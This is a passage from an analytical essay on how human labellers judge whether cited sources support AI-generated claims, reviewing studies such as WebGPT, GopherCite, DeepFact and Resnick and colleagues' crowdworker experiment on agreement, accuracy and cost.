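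WebGPT's labellers could record different levels of support for each claim. This lets labellers distinguish a doubtful "late" from a serious error, but they have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins, just as fact-checkers have to agree on what counts as half true.

Another approach is to split the sentence before labelling it. "The subway opened in 1904" and "it opened late in the year" can each be given a clear label. But splitting can hide errors in what the parts imply together. Suppose an article reports that a mayor resigned in January because of illness and that auditors found fraud in March. The summary "Auditors found fraud at the town hall. The mayor resigned." contains two supported statements, but together they suggest that the fraud caused the resignation. Rashkin and colleagues had labellers judge whole summaries partly to catch errors of this kind.

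These are mostly choices for the project to make, and a clear instruction with a few examples can settle them. Any rule will seem unfair in some cases, but labellers can usually follow it without special knowledge. They are more likely to need that knowledge when deciding which sources to trust, which claims need a source, and what a reader may infer from a source.

### Which sources are reliable

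WebGPT's labellers had to rate the sources themselves. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance on this involved difficult judgement calls and that they didn't expect everyone to agree with it. The five most active of the 56 contractors also provided about half of the data, so the reward model could have learned their particular ideas about what a good source looks like.

Studies suggest that people who rate news sources professionally agree fairly well. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found that they generally correlated highly. But two experts can rank sites in the same order and still disagree about which ones are good enough to support a claim. WebGPT's labellers also had to assess company websites, blogs and health pages, which ratings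 of news sites mostly don't cover.

Wikipedia's editors, who have worked on the same problem for two decades, favour published sources with a reputation for checking facts, but they also consider which claim the source is meant to support. Under their guidelines, a company's website is an acceptable source for the year the company opened, but a poor one for whether its products work. The editors also keep a public list of ratings for sources that come up repeatedly. They rate articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable and most of those by its outside contributors as generally unreliable, though both appear on the same website. A labeller who sees only "forbes.com" and a short extract may not be able to tell which kind of article it is.

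There is very little direct evidence on how well labellers agree about the reliability of individual pages. One small test comes from *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), a study of how AI search agents respond to bad evidence. The researchers had a language model write web documents that were meant to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and either accurate or inaccurate. To check that this had worked, three colleagues labelled a sample of 50 documents, with at least two judging each one. The labellers also saw the evidence behind the original question.

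| Judgement | Match with the intended label | Raw agreement between labellers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the document trustworthy? | 96.4% | 93.8% | 0.86 |
| Is the document accurate? | 85.5% | 81.2% | 0.64 |

Labellers agreed more about whether to trust a document than about whether it was accurate. This would be encouraging for WebGPT's procedure, but the test was much easier than judging real web pages. The untrustworthy documents had addresses from a list of fake and misleading websites, and the model that wrote them was told to make them look unreliable. Rousseau and colleagues themselves call some of the warning signs "almost caricatural".

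They also defined trustworthiness by a document's style, structure and web address, not its accuracy, so a polished page full of errors was meant to count as trustworthy. The kappa of 0.86 therefore shows that people can agree about which pages look reliable when the differences are obvious. The outdated hospital page would be a harder test. So would a well-written article from a campaign group, because labellers may judge the source by whether they share its politics.

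Most of the disagreement about accuracy probably arose because labellers were strict. They rejected the document in 13 of 69 judgements where it was meant to be accurate, but accepted it in only one of 31 where it was meant to be inaccurate. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that some documents were only partly correct, which would make this another case of uncertainty about partial support.

A project could avoid much of the disagreement about sources by rating each website once and giving every labeller the same list. This would also save time, because the same sites tend to recur. But wherever the list was wrong, labellers would all make the same error. They would also need a way to flag a bad page on a good site.

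### Claims too obvious to need a source

A model that cited a source for every claim as obvious as "Paris is in France" would be tiresome to read. WebGPT avoids this by making an exception for common knowledge, but the label then depends partly on each labeller's background again.

In one example from GopherCite, the question was which town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, is home to a rugby league team. The model answered "Castleford" and quoted a passage describing the town as home to the Castleford Tigers. The answer is right, but labellers marked it as unsupported, presumably because the passage mentions neither the river nor the county. Under WebGPT's rule, a labeller from Yorkshire could reasonably count Castleford's location as common knowledge, which a labeller from Texas probably wouldn't do.

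Even a small number of uncited claims can noticeably reduce agreement between labellers. Suppose that 20% of a model's claims have no source, that half of the labellers would regard any one of these as common knowledge, and that labellers always agree about the cited claims. Two labellers will then agree, on average, about only half of the uncited claims, which reduces their overall agreement from 100% to 90%.

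Human writers often rely on what their readers already know. Rashkin and colleagues had labellers check 200 news summaries based on highlights that journalists had written for their own articles. The labellers judged that the articles fully supported only 54% of the summaries they could understand. In one, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which was not in the article. The journalist may well have assumed that readers of the sports pages already knew the league table. Under a strict support label this is a fault, but WebGPT's rule would excuse it if the labeller followed English football.

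Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for anything that people have challenged or are likely to challenge. An editor therefore has to ask whether others would dispute a claim. This is a slightly better question than whether the claim seems obvious, because people are often sure of things that others would dispute. Editors still disagree about obvious claims, and have written separate essays for and against needing to cite that the sky is blue.

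In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Fetahu and colleagues (2019) studied how Wikipedia editors decide whether a sentence needs a citation. They asked editors of several language editions to label sentences that needed one, and used the results to list the reasons for requiring or not requiring a citation. Reasons for requiring one include quotations, statistics, scientific claims and claims about people's private lives, while reasons for not requiring one include "common knowledge".

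A labelling project could borrow the first part of that list. If the instructions require a source for every number, date, quotation and statement about a living person, labellers don't have to decide whether those claims are obvious. The exception for common knowledge would then cover fewer claims, and fewer of the specific details that models tend to get wrong. A stricter option is to drop the exception, as Rashkin and colleagues did, and accept that some harmless sentences will fail.

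### What a reader may infer

A source often supports a claim without stating it. In the example about George Harrison, the passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a reader can work out that he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues count the claim as attributable under a definition that allows reasoning and arithmetic over several facts.

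They also told labellers to apply the "according to" test strictly and to make no assumptions beyond the text. In practice, arithmetic is hard to do without assumptions. In their example, a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the labeller has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions, which the source states only for the first.

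Labellers sometimes have to infer who a passage is about. A model stated that Ann Veneman had received an award from a university in 2009, but the source passage called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five labellers marked the claim as not attributable. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of conversational answers, most of their disagreements with the regular labellers were about names. In one case, the regular labellers accepted a passage about "mayer" as evidence about the singer John Mayer. The researchers, who had written the rule and trained the labellers to use it, rejected the passage as ambiguous, although it goes on to mention "john mayer items".

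Rules can settle many of these cases. The researchers found that they had to tell labellers when a surname was enough to identify a person, and when a place name could stand alone. Wikipedia's policy on original research lets editors make routine calculations, such as working out someone's age, if other editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly.

Claims about causes are harder to judge. GopherCite's answer to one question was that Swiss watches "are so sought after because they cover the entire price range". The quotation it cited says that Swiss watches cover the entire price range, but not that people want them for this reason. Labellers still marked the answer as supported, and they may have read the quotation as an explanation because it appeared next to a question that asked for one. A strict labeller should have rejected the answer, because the statement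 "According to this page, people want Swiss watches because they cover the entire price range" is false.

Combining several sources makes this problem worse. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signalled a higher risk of death, and that a drug called flecainide suppressed them. A model could cite an accurate source for each fact and still wrongly conclude that flecainide helps these patients survive. Results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1989, showed that more patients died on flecainide, or on the similar drug encainide, than on a placebo.

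Wikipedia forbids editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. A labelling project could adopt the same rule, with an exception for routine calculations. The rule would reject some good reasoning, including much of what makes a research assistant useful, but labellers would no longer have to decide whether a chain of medical evidence holds together. GopherCite allowed only one quotation per answer, which avoided this issue but meant that a true answer would fail if its evidence was spread over two pages, as it may have been for Castleford.

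Technical sources can make even a single step difficult. Rashkin and colleagues describe a question about the Krebs cycle, part of how cells release energy, where the source is a table of substrates, products and enzymes. Someone without a background in biochemistry can't tell what the table implies. The researchers told labellers to flag such a source instead of guessing. Flagging removed the item from that labeller's queue, but others could still label it. Flagging is better than collecting guesses, but a citation only makes a technical claim easier to judge if the source explains the point in terms the labeller understands.

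The written rules also seem to leave much for labellers to interpret. Menick and colleagues tested their first 100 recruits on 20 comparisons and kept only the 24 who matched the researchers' ratings at least 85% of the time. The 85% requirement covered preferences between answers as well as judgements of plausibility and support. Some recruits failed because they preferred different answers, which is little evidence that they judged support differently. But screening like this makes labels more consistent partly by selecting people who already make the same judgement calls as the researchers.

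Recording the judgement calls separately would help, at least for a sample of claims. A labeller could say whether the passage states the claim, name any inference or background knowledge needed to connect the two, and note any reason to think the claim is false. Someone else could rate the source. The pharmacist with the old hospital page would then record that the page states the claim, that no inference is needed, and that the rules changed in 2016. The project could use these answers to work out a strict support label, and could also send the claim to someone qualified to check the new rules.

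## Whether sources make labels more accurate and quicker to produce

WebGPT's design depends on labellers being quicker and more accurate when they see evidence than when they see only the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang et al., March 2026) tested a similar idea by measuring how often specialists labelled claims correctly, first on their own and then after reading an AI checker's verdict and evidence.

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a paper as first author, and three AI research systems wrote reports in reply. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. This produced 15 reports, so there were probably only about five specialists.

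The researchers picked about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. Specialists judged each claim against the published literature, not just the report's own references. The labels therefore measure factual accuracy, although one of the options was "supported".

The 621 claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports to add the kinds of error that research systems make, such as citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

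After labelling everything alone, the labellers reviewed the work of three checkers, each stronger than the last. They were told that both their own labels and the checkers' contained mistakes, and that they should change a label only if the checker had better evidence or reasoning.

| Round | Checker under review | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
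|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | General-purpose AI agent (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the team's own checker. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then queries each document for details the summary left out.

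### What happened in the first review

Huang and colleagues break down the known-answer claims by who was right before and after a review. The totals match those of the first review round, and the percentages match these counts.

| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after review | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
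| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

The specialists alone were right on 87 claims (61%) and the checker on 104 (73%). After the review the specialists were right on 115 (80%), more than if they had simply copied the checker. They accepted the correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the checker was right, and gave up a correct label in 4 of the 23 cases where only they were right.

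They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. The share of claims that both get wrong is the quantity *s* in the earlier formulas for comparing a person with a checker. A review of disputes can't measure *s*, but the hidden answers showed that it was 11% here. Even a specialist who settled every dispute correctly would have got only 127 claims right (89%). The final score reached 130 only because the later checkers found errors that the specialist and the first checker had both missed.

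A project can get most of this gain by reviewing only some of the disputes. The researchers used their data to simulate specialists reviewing a random share of the disputes in each round. Reviewing three quarters of them gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, and reviewing half gave 85.3%.

### A test made mostly of false claims

The specialists' score of 60.8% mostly reflects errors they missed, because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims contained a planted error. They caught at least 64 of these errors (53%), if they accepted all 23 sound claims, and at most 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, which is also higher than the specialists' score after the first review.

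Errors were much less common among the unaltered claims, of which 27% were unsupported. The hypothetical labellers below show how much the mix of claims matters.

| | Rejects unsupported claims | Accepts supported claims | Score on the known-answer claims | Score when 27% are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting labeller | 55% | 90% | 61% | 81% |
| Suspicious labeller | 85% | 60% | 81% | 67% |

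A labeller who went from trusting to suspicious would match the specialists' improvement in the first review while getting worse at labelling ordinary claims. The first checker may have pushed them in this direction. The paper's results table seems to have two of its figures in the wrong columns. In the order that fits its overall accuracy, they mean that it accepted only 58% of the claims that the final benchmark counts as supported. Suspicion is a less likely explanation for the later gains, because DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% of those claims with GPT-4.1 and 92% with GPT-5. (The final labels are not an independent standard, since these checkers helped to shape them.)

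The same specialists also saw the same claims up to four times, so some of the improvement could have come from looking again, or from what they had learned about the subject in the meantime. A control group that rechecked its labels without a checker's help would have shown how much of the improvement came from these effects.

The reports already cited sources for many claims when the specialists scored 60.8%. The reviews added a verdict, an argument, and evidence that someone else had found and read. DeepFact is therefore good evidence that reviewing a reasoned case helps, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a citation alone.

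Huang and colleagues also had the checkers review one another's labels. In every pairing, the reviewed labels were more accurate than the checker's original labels, so the benefit does not depend entirely on having a human reviewer. Some of it probably comes from comparing two searches of the literature.

### What the labels cost

The project took more than 400 hours of expert work, including the team's own labelling of 323 computer science claims. That averages about 25 minutes for each of the 944 claims, or roughly $13 at the specialists' average pay of $30 an hour. The automated checkers cost much less, at $0.62 per claim for the general-purpose agent and $1.16 for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1.

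The specialists spent about two thirds of their time on the first, unaided round. The three reviews took the remaining third and raised measured accuracy by 30 percentage points. Dividing each round's share of the time by its number of claims shows that a claim took a little over half as long in the first review as in the initial check, and about 30% as long in the later reviews. The shorter times can't be attributed to the checkers' evidence alone, because the specialists already knew the claims and much of the literature.

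A project could save more by skipping the unaided round and having specialists review a checker's work from the start. But this would be a different experiment, and specialists who had not formed their own view might be easier to mislead.

### Using recorded evidence to recheck old labels

Evidence can also help people correct a label years later. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on samples from three older benchmarks and rechecked claims where its verdict differed from the human label. One of these benchmarks, SciFact, pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts and marks the sentences that justify each label. The other two, ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench, were built from language models' answers and do not record comparable reasons for each claim.

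| Benchmark | Disagreements | Result of the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 of 188 | In 12, the recorded evidence did not justify the label. Of the other 17, experts sided with the checker on 4 and the benchmark on 6, and could not settle 7 |
| ExpertQA | 90 of 200 | 14 were not checkable statements. Of 30 others rechecked, experts sided with the checker on 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 36 of 200 | The researchers judged that 32 probably reflected problems with the labels |

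The SciFact benchmark labelled as true a claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The abstract recorded with the claim reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also describes a rare mutation whose carriers had about twice the odds of the disease, although the uncertainty range for that estimate just included no effect. A reader can see from the abstract alone that the claim is too broad, but without it would have had to check the claim from scratch.

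The recheck supports the checker less strongly than the summary figures suggest. Huang and colleagues estimate the checker's true accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%, up from 84.6%, by counting all 12 cases of poor evidence in its favour and assuming that it was right in 40% of the remaining 17. But poor evidence for a label doesn't show that the opposite label is correct. On Factcheck-Bench they give a corrected figure of 93.0%, but accepting the checker's answer in 32 of the 36 disagreements would give 98%. The experts who rechecked ExpertQA could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the same pages as the checker.

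### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment separated two kinds of help that DeepFact combined. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 crowd workers and split them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool readers, and checking each claim required at least two sentences of evidence.

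One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, which totalled nearly 1,900 words. A third saw the claim with a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same paragraphs, including a verdict on whether the claim was true. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

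People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw passages and 74% for those who also saw an explanation. People took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations. Explanations gave similar accuracy in less time overall, but the results differ when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation had reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them.

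| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages gave them little protection, and the gain over explanations alone was not statistically significant, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read the passages. Seeing arguments for both sides did protect people from wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

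We can use these rates to work out when explanations lead to more accurate labels than passages do. If explanations are right for a share r of claims, people who read them will be right on 0.87r + 0.35(1 − r) of the claims, and people who read the passages will be right on 0.79r + 0.54(1 − r). Explanations therefore give higher accuracy when r is above about 0.70. Current models would easily exceed that on claims like these, so the overall comparison would probably now favour explanations. But a stronger model's mistakes will tend to be on harder claims and come with better arguments, and people might resist them even less often than they resisted GPT-3.5's. When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which stronger models presumably do less. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false and then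 gave details that confirmed it.

If errors are independent, the earlier formula for noise implies that matching the precision of one clean label takes about 4.7 labels at 73% accuracy (with passages) or 4.3 at 74% (with explanations). That is roughly 12 minutes of work with passages and 4.4 minutes with explanations. However, people who read the same wrong explanation will tend to make the same error. Explanations therefore save time for a project that collects one label per claim, but a project that relies on majority votes may be paying several people to repeat the model's verdict.

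These workers were slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 itself (74% against 78%), while DeepFact's specialists ended up much more accurate than their first checker. The specialists knew the subject, and they had looked for evidence and chosen a label before they saw the machine's. Either difference could explain the result. If choosing a label first is what helps, it would be worth asking labellers to do so before showing them the machine's, at least on claims where a mistake would be serious.

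The 14-point gain from passages is relative to people who saw only the claim and were mostly guessing. A labeller without citations would normally search the web, so the experiment shows that evidence helps, but not that supplied evidence is better than what labellers would find themselves. In 18.5% of cases, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed, and people with passages were less accurate on those claims.

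### Quotation and paraphrase

How closely an answer follows its sources affects how long people take to label whether the sources support it. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 crowd workers check answers to 480 questions, written in different styles by seven systems. The workers decided whether the sources cited for a sentence together supported everything in it. The researchers timed each decision and compared that time with the same worker's average for sentences made of direct quotations.

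Rewording the quotations added more than 40% to the checking time, even though the paraphrases were meant to contain exactly the same information. Sentences that condensed or combined the quotations took longer still. The slowest sentences took about three times as long as quotations. They came from a system that had GPT-4 answer without sources and then searched for them, which gave the labeller about three citations to check per sentence instead of one or two. Faulty citations also slow people down, but they don't explain the pattern, which remained when the researchers counted only sentences that the sources fully supported.

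Quotations had an advantage partly because workers were told to trust that each one matched its source word for word, so they only had to check whether the system had taken it out of context. A project could offer the same guarantee by using software to compare the text, but labellers who had to confirm the wording themselves would save less time.

Quotations can still mislead, even when the words are accurate. One answer about Indian law quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a quiz question that asked readers which of several statements were correct.

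The answers that were quicker to check were also less useful. When asked whether two films' directors came from the same country, the quoting system gave four facts about the films and directors but didn't answer the question. A condensed version said no and named both nationalities in one sentence, but a labeller has to combine three citations to check it. Condensed answers averaged 33 words, against 57 for quoted answers, yet took about as long to check in full, or longer. To get labels quickly, a project could ask the model for a plain answer followed by the quotations that support it, so that the labeller checks a short inference from text already on the screen.

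Worledge and colleagues reviewed some of the citations that workers had marked as supporting no part of a sentence, but did not otherwise measure whether the workers' labels were correct. In quoted answers, workers had marked 16 of 1,466 citations this way, and the researchers agreed with only three. In condensed answers, they agreed with 23 of the 40 they reviewed. Most of the marks on quoted answers were mistakes because there were so few real faults. A project that rechecks its negative labels, as suggested earlier for long sources, should expect to overturn many of them when the model cites well. The researchers did not check for citations that workers had wrongly accepted.

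### Pointing labellers to the right passage

When a citation points to a whole document, the labeller has to find the relevant part. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that cites short passages instead. It selects the passages from the sources before writing, groups them by planned sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group, which serves as the sentence's citations.

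In question answering, citing short passages instead of whole documents cut the cited text from an average of 2,153 tokens (roughly 1,600 words) per sentence of the answer to 65. A variant that planned and wrote the answer in one step cited 48 tokens per sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues report that people's checking effort fell by about half, which is a large saving but much smaller than the 97% cut in text. Labellers probably never read whole documents closely, and they still have to understand the claim and compare it with the evidence.

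Short citations can also leave out something the labeller needs. If a citation includes "she resigned in May" but omits the sentence that names her, a strict labeller will reject a claim that the full article supports. The researchers used an automatic checker to estimate the share of sentences that were supported by their citations. For answers to questions, the share rose from 50% to 79%, partly because the older system had left a quarter of its sentences uncited. For news summaries, it fell from 89% to 80%.

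Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found in *LongEval* that highlighted passages made very little difference when people checked long summaries. They altered 50 clauses in summaries of science fiction stories about 5,000 words long, for example by changing a name or adding a "not", and mixed them with 50 unaltered clauses. Labellers judged which clauses were faithful to the story, using no highlights, highlights chosen by software, or highlights chosen by hand by the researchers.

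| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights saved time at the start, when labellers did not know the story. Once they could remember where things happened, the advantage disappeared. This may explain why short citations helped so much more in Slobodkin and colleagues' test. Someone checking a web answer may face a new page with every citation, so they can't rely on memory the way someone checking dozens of claims against one story can. A project could get some of the same benefit without highlights by giving all the claims about one source to the same labeller.

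Accuracy was already above 90% without highlights, so there was little room to improve it. The altered clauses were also simpler than many real errors. Krishna and colleagues therefore asked for the views of five labellers who had used highlights on model-written summaries. Four said the highlights were only sometimes useful. They helped most when a summary was largely correct and close to the source's wording. One labeller said the highlights were "often a mess" in poor summaries.

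The study also compared judging summaries whole with judging them in parts. Three people rated each of 120 summaries as a whole, and three labellers judged the same summaries clause by clause, with their labels averaged into a score out of 100. The typical spread between people's scores for the same summary was 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-by-clause scores. Some of this difference arises because averaging many small judgements cancels out random slips. The smaller spread therefore does not show that the individual labels were more accurate. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause labels also showed where the errors were.

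Clause-by-clause labelling requires more decisions per summary. When each labeller judged a random half of the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the full version, but the spread between labellers increased by 30% to 40%. Labelling half the clauses could be a good choice for a project that only needs to compare systems, but it is a poor choice for one that has to find every error.

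Labellers usually searched the source for keywords as well, particularly before marking a clause as wrong, since that label depends on the whole document. It would make sense to let labellers accept a claim based on the highlighted passage if it is clear in context, but require them to search the full source before rejecting one.

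## Whether sources make labellers agree

Nakano and colleagues say that judging claims against sources, as WebGPT's labellers did, "improves agreement rates between labelers". They report that labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 74% of the time. But they give no figure for the same task without sources, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the sources raised agreement.

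The rates also measure how often people preferred the same answer, rather than how often they agreed on support labels. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. If one person preferred an answer and the other rated the two equally good, that counted as half an agreement. Someone choosing at random would score about 50%.

Two labellers can agree about every citation and still disagree about which answer is more useful. If 40% of the pairs are so evenly matched that labellers effectively choose at random, and they agree on 88% of the rest, their overall agreement will be 73%. Agreement about support could therefore have been much higher than 73%, or no higher.

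Labellers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with the researchers on 74%. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers had made independent mistakes, then by the earlier formula each labeller would have been wrong about 16% of the time and would have agreed with the researchers on 84% of comparisons. The lower figure suggests that the researchers' choices were about as noisy as the labellers', even though the researchers had written the rules. Close calls between similar answers would produce this pattern. If they were the cause, more training would not have raised agreement much.

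Labellers had no references when they judged the comparison with Reddit answers. An agreement rate from that comparison would still not have shown whether sources make labellers agree, because the labellers, the instructions and half of the answers were also different.

### An experiment that varied the evidence

A controlled experiment by Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, comes closer to answering whether sources make labellers agree. It randomly assigned American crowd workers to one of three ways of judging 368 news articles. Workers in all three groups rated how misleading an article was, from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading").

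Workers in the "no research" group opened the article and rated it. Those in the "own search" group first had to look for evidence that supported or challenged the article and paste in a link to the best they found. Those in the "shared links" group reviewed up to four links that the own-search group had found, without searching themselves, and chose the best one. These links were the most popular one among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall, though the same link often filled more than one of these places.

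In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four experienced journalists rated the articles too.

| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Correlation between average liberal and average conservative ratings | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Correlation between one rater and one journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
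| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than differences between people rating the same article. It is 1 if raters agree exactly on every article, and about 0 if ratings of the same article are no more alike than ratings of different articles.

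Raters agreed most when they were given the same links, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was also smallest. Both results favour the idea behind WebGPT, but the improvement in agreement was modest. Differences between raters of the same article accounted for about half of all the variation when they shared links, compared with 54% when they searched for themselves.

How much research narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives depended on the articles. About 200 of the articles came from a set that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. On the political articles in this set, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.69 with no research, 0.81 when labellers searched for themselves and 0.79 with shared links. Research raised agreement considerably on these articles, where the two groups differed most, but sharing links did no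 better than searching separately. On the non-political articles, the three correlations were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98.

The remaining articles were popular stories from mainstream and low-quality news sites. The correlation hardly changed on these, at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85. Resnick and colleagues don't explain why evidence made so little difference there.

### More agreement and a worse match with journalists

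Rating claims from shared links seems closer to labelling with citations, but workers who searched for themselves agreed better with journalists. Resnick and colleagues averaged the ratings of a panel of workers and correlated the averages with a single journalist's ratings. They did the same with panels of one, two or three of the other journalists, whose correlations were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.73. About 15 workers who had searched for themselves predicted a fourth journalist's ratings as well as three journalists did. With shared links, even all 54 workers together predicted them less well than three journalists.

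A standard formula for averages explains how raters can agree more and yet do worse as a panel. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters in the same group, which is close to the intraclass correlation, and let r be the correlation between one rater and one journalist. The average of k raters then has a correlation with the journalist of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

As the panel grows, this approaches r/√ρ. Putting in the figures from the table gives a ceiling of about 0.71 with no research, 0.77 with own search and 0.73 with shared links. (The formula reproduces the panel results to within about 0.01.)

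For a single rater, r was almost the same in the two research conditions (0.521 and 0.524). Raters with shared links agreed more with one another, so ρ was higher and the ceiling was lower, but they did not agree noticeably more with the journalists. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links led people to make the same mistakes, which is the kind of shared error described earlier.

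They describe each rating as the sum of the truth, an offset that the whole group shares, and noise that varies from person to person. Averaging many ratings removes the noise but leaves the offset. Agreement within a group rises when the noise shrinks, but it can also rise when the offsets vary more from article to article, such as when a misleading link shifts everyone's rating of one article in the same direction. Measuring agreement alone does not show which of these has happened.

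Letting raters search for their own sources had a clear advantage only with several raters. Resnick and colleagues found that with a single rater, shared links did better in 71.5% of random resamples of their articles, but with groups of five, own search did better in 98.4%. On this evidence, a project that collects one label per claim has no reason to prefer own search, and shared links are probably quicker to use.

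#### Unequal drop-out

The random assignment was not perfectly preserved, because only 28% of the people assigned to search for themselves passed the qualification round, compared with 41% in the no-research group and 39% in the shared-links group. The instructions for searching were more complicated, so more people gave up or failed the quiz about them.

People who passed the harder quiz were more likely to go on to rate articles (80% did, against about 65% in the other two groups), which made the total losses more similar. Between 23% and 26% of the people assigned to each condition rated at least one article. Even so, those who passed the harder quiz may have been more diligent or skilled than the raters who remained in the other groups.

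Drop-out could therefore explain part of why raters who did their own searches matched journalists better. It is less likely to explain why raters with shared links agreed with one another more. More diligent raters should also agree with one another more, so if drop-out left more of them in the own-search group, it would have raised agreement there and hidden some of the benefit of sharing links.

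The comparison between shared links and no research is less vulnerable to the problem, because similar shares of people qualified. But the researchers paid $1 per article in both research conditions and 50 cents in the no-research condition, and the higher pay may have encouraged some extra effort.

#### The journalists as a standard

The journalists searched for their own sources. Workers who also searched were therefore compared with people who had followed the same procedure, and they may have found the same pages. The workers given shared links might have matched the journalists better if the journalists had used those links too.

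Liberal raters also matched the journalists better than conservatives did. When raters had searched for evidence themselves, it took about two liberals to equal one journalist, but five or six conservatives. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects the journalists' political leaning or a difference in expertise between the groups of raters. Agreement with journalists is evidence of accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, as Uscinski argued about agreement between fact-checkers.

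#### How far the result applies to citations

WebGPT's labellers saw sources that the model had chosen. The shared links in the experiment came from people with different politics, who had looked for evidence both for and against an article. Labellers could make the same errors more often when all their evidence comes from the system that made the claim.

The raters also answered a different question from WebGPT's labellers. Even with shared links, they had to decide whether an article was misleading, which can be subjective. The WebGPT labellers' work included deciding whether references supported individual claims, which may be easier to agree about. The experiment tested the effect of giving everyone the same evidence, but not of asking a narrower question.

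Timing may also have favoured having workers search for their own sources. They rated the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up later reporting or a fact-check. If the claim were about yesterday's news, five people searching separately might find little more than repetitions of the same early report.

### Different evidence and different readings

Two labellers who search for themselves can disagree because they found different evidence or because they read the same evidence differently. In the metformin example, a supplied citation would prevent the disagreement that arises when one labeller finds the old rule and the other finds the new one. They could still disagree about how strictly to read the claim.

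Figures from Amatya and colleagues give a rough size for each component. When they switched their automatic checker from web results to Wikipedia, it reached the same verdict on only 73% to 76% of the claims from the five models that wrote full biographies. The checker was the same each time, so the evidence must account for nearly all of the difference.

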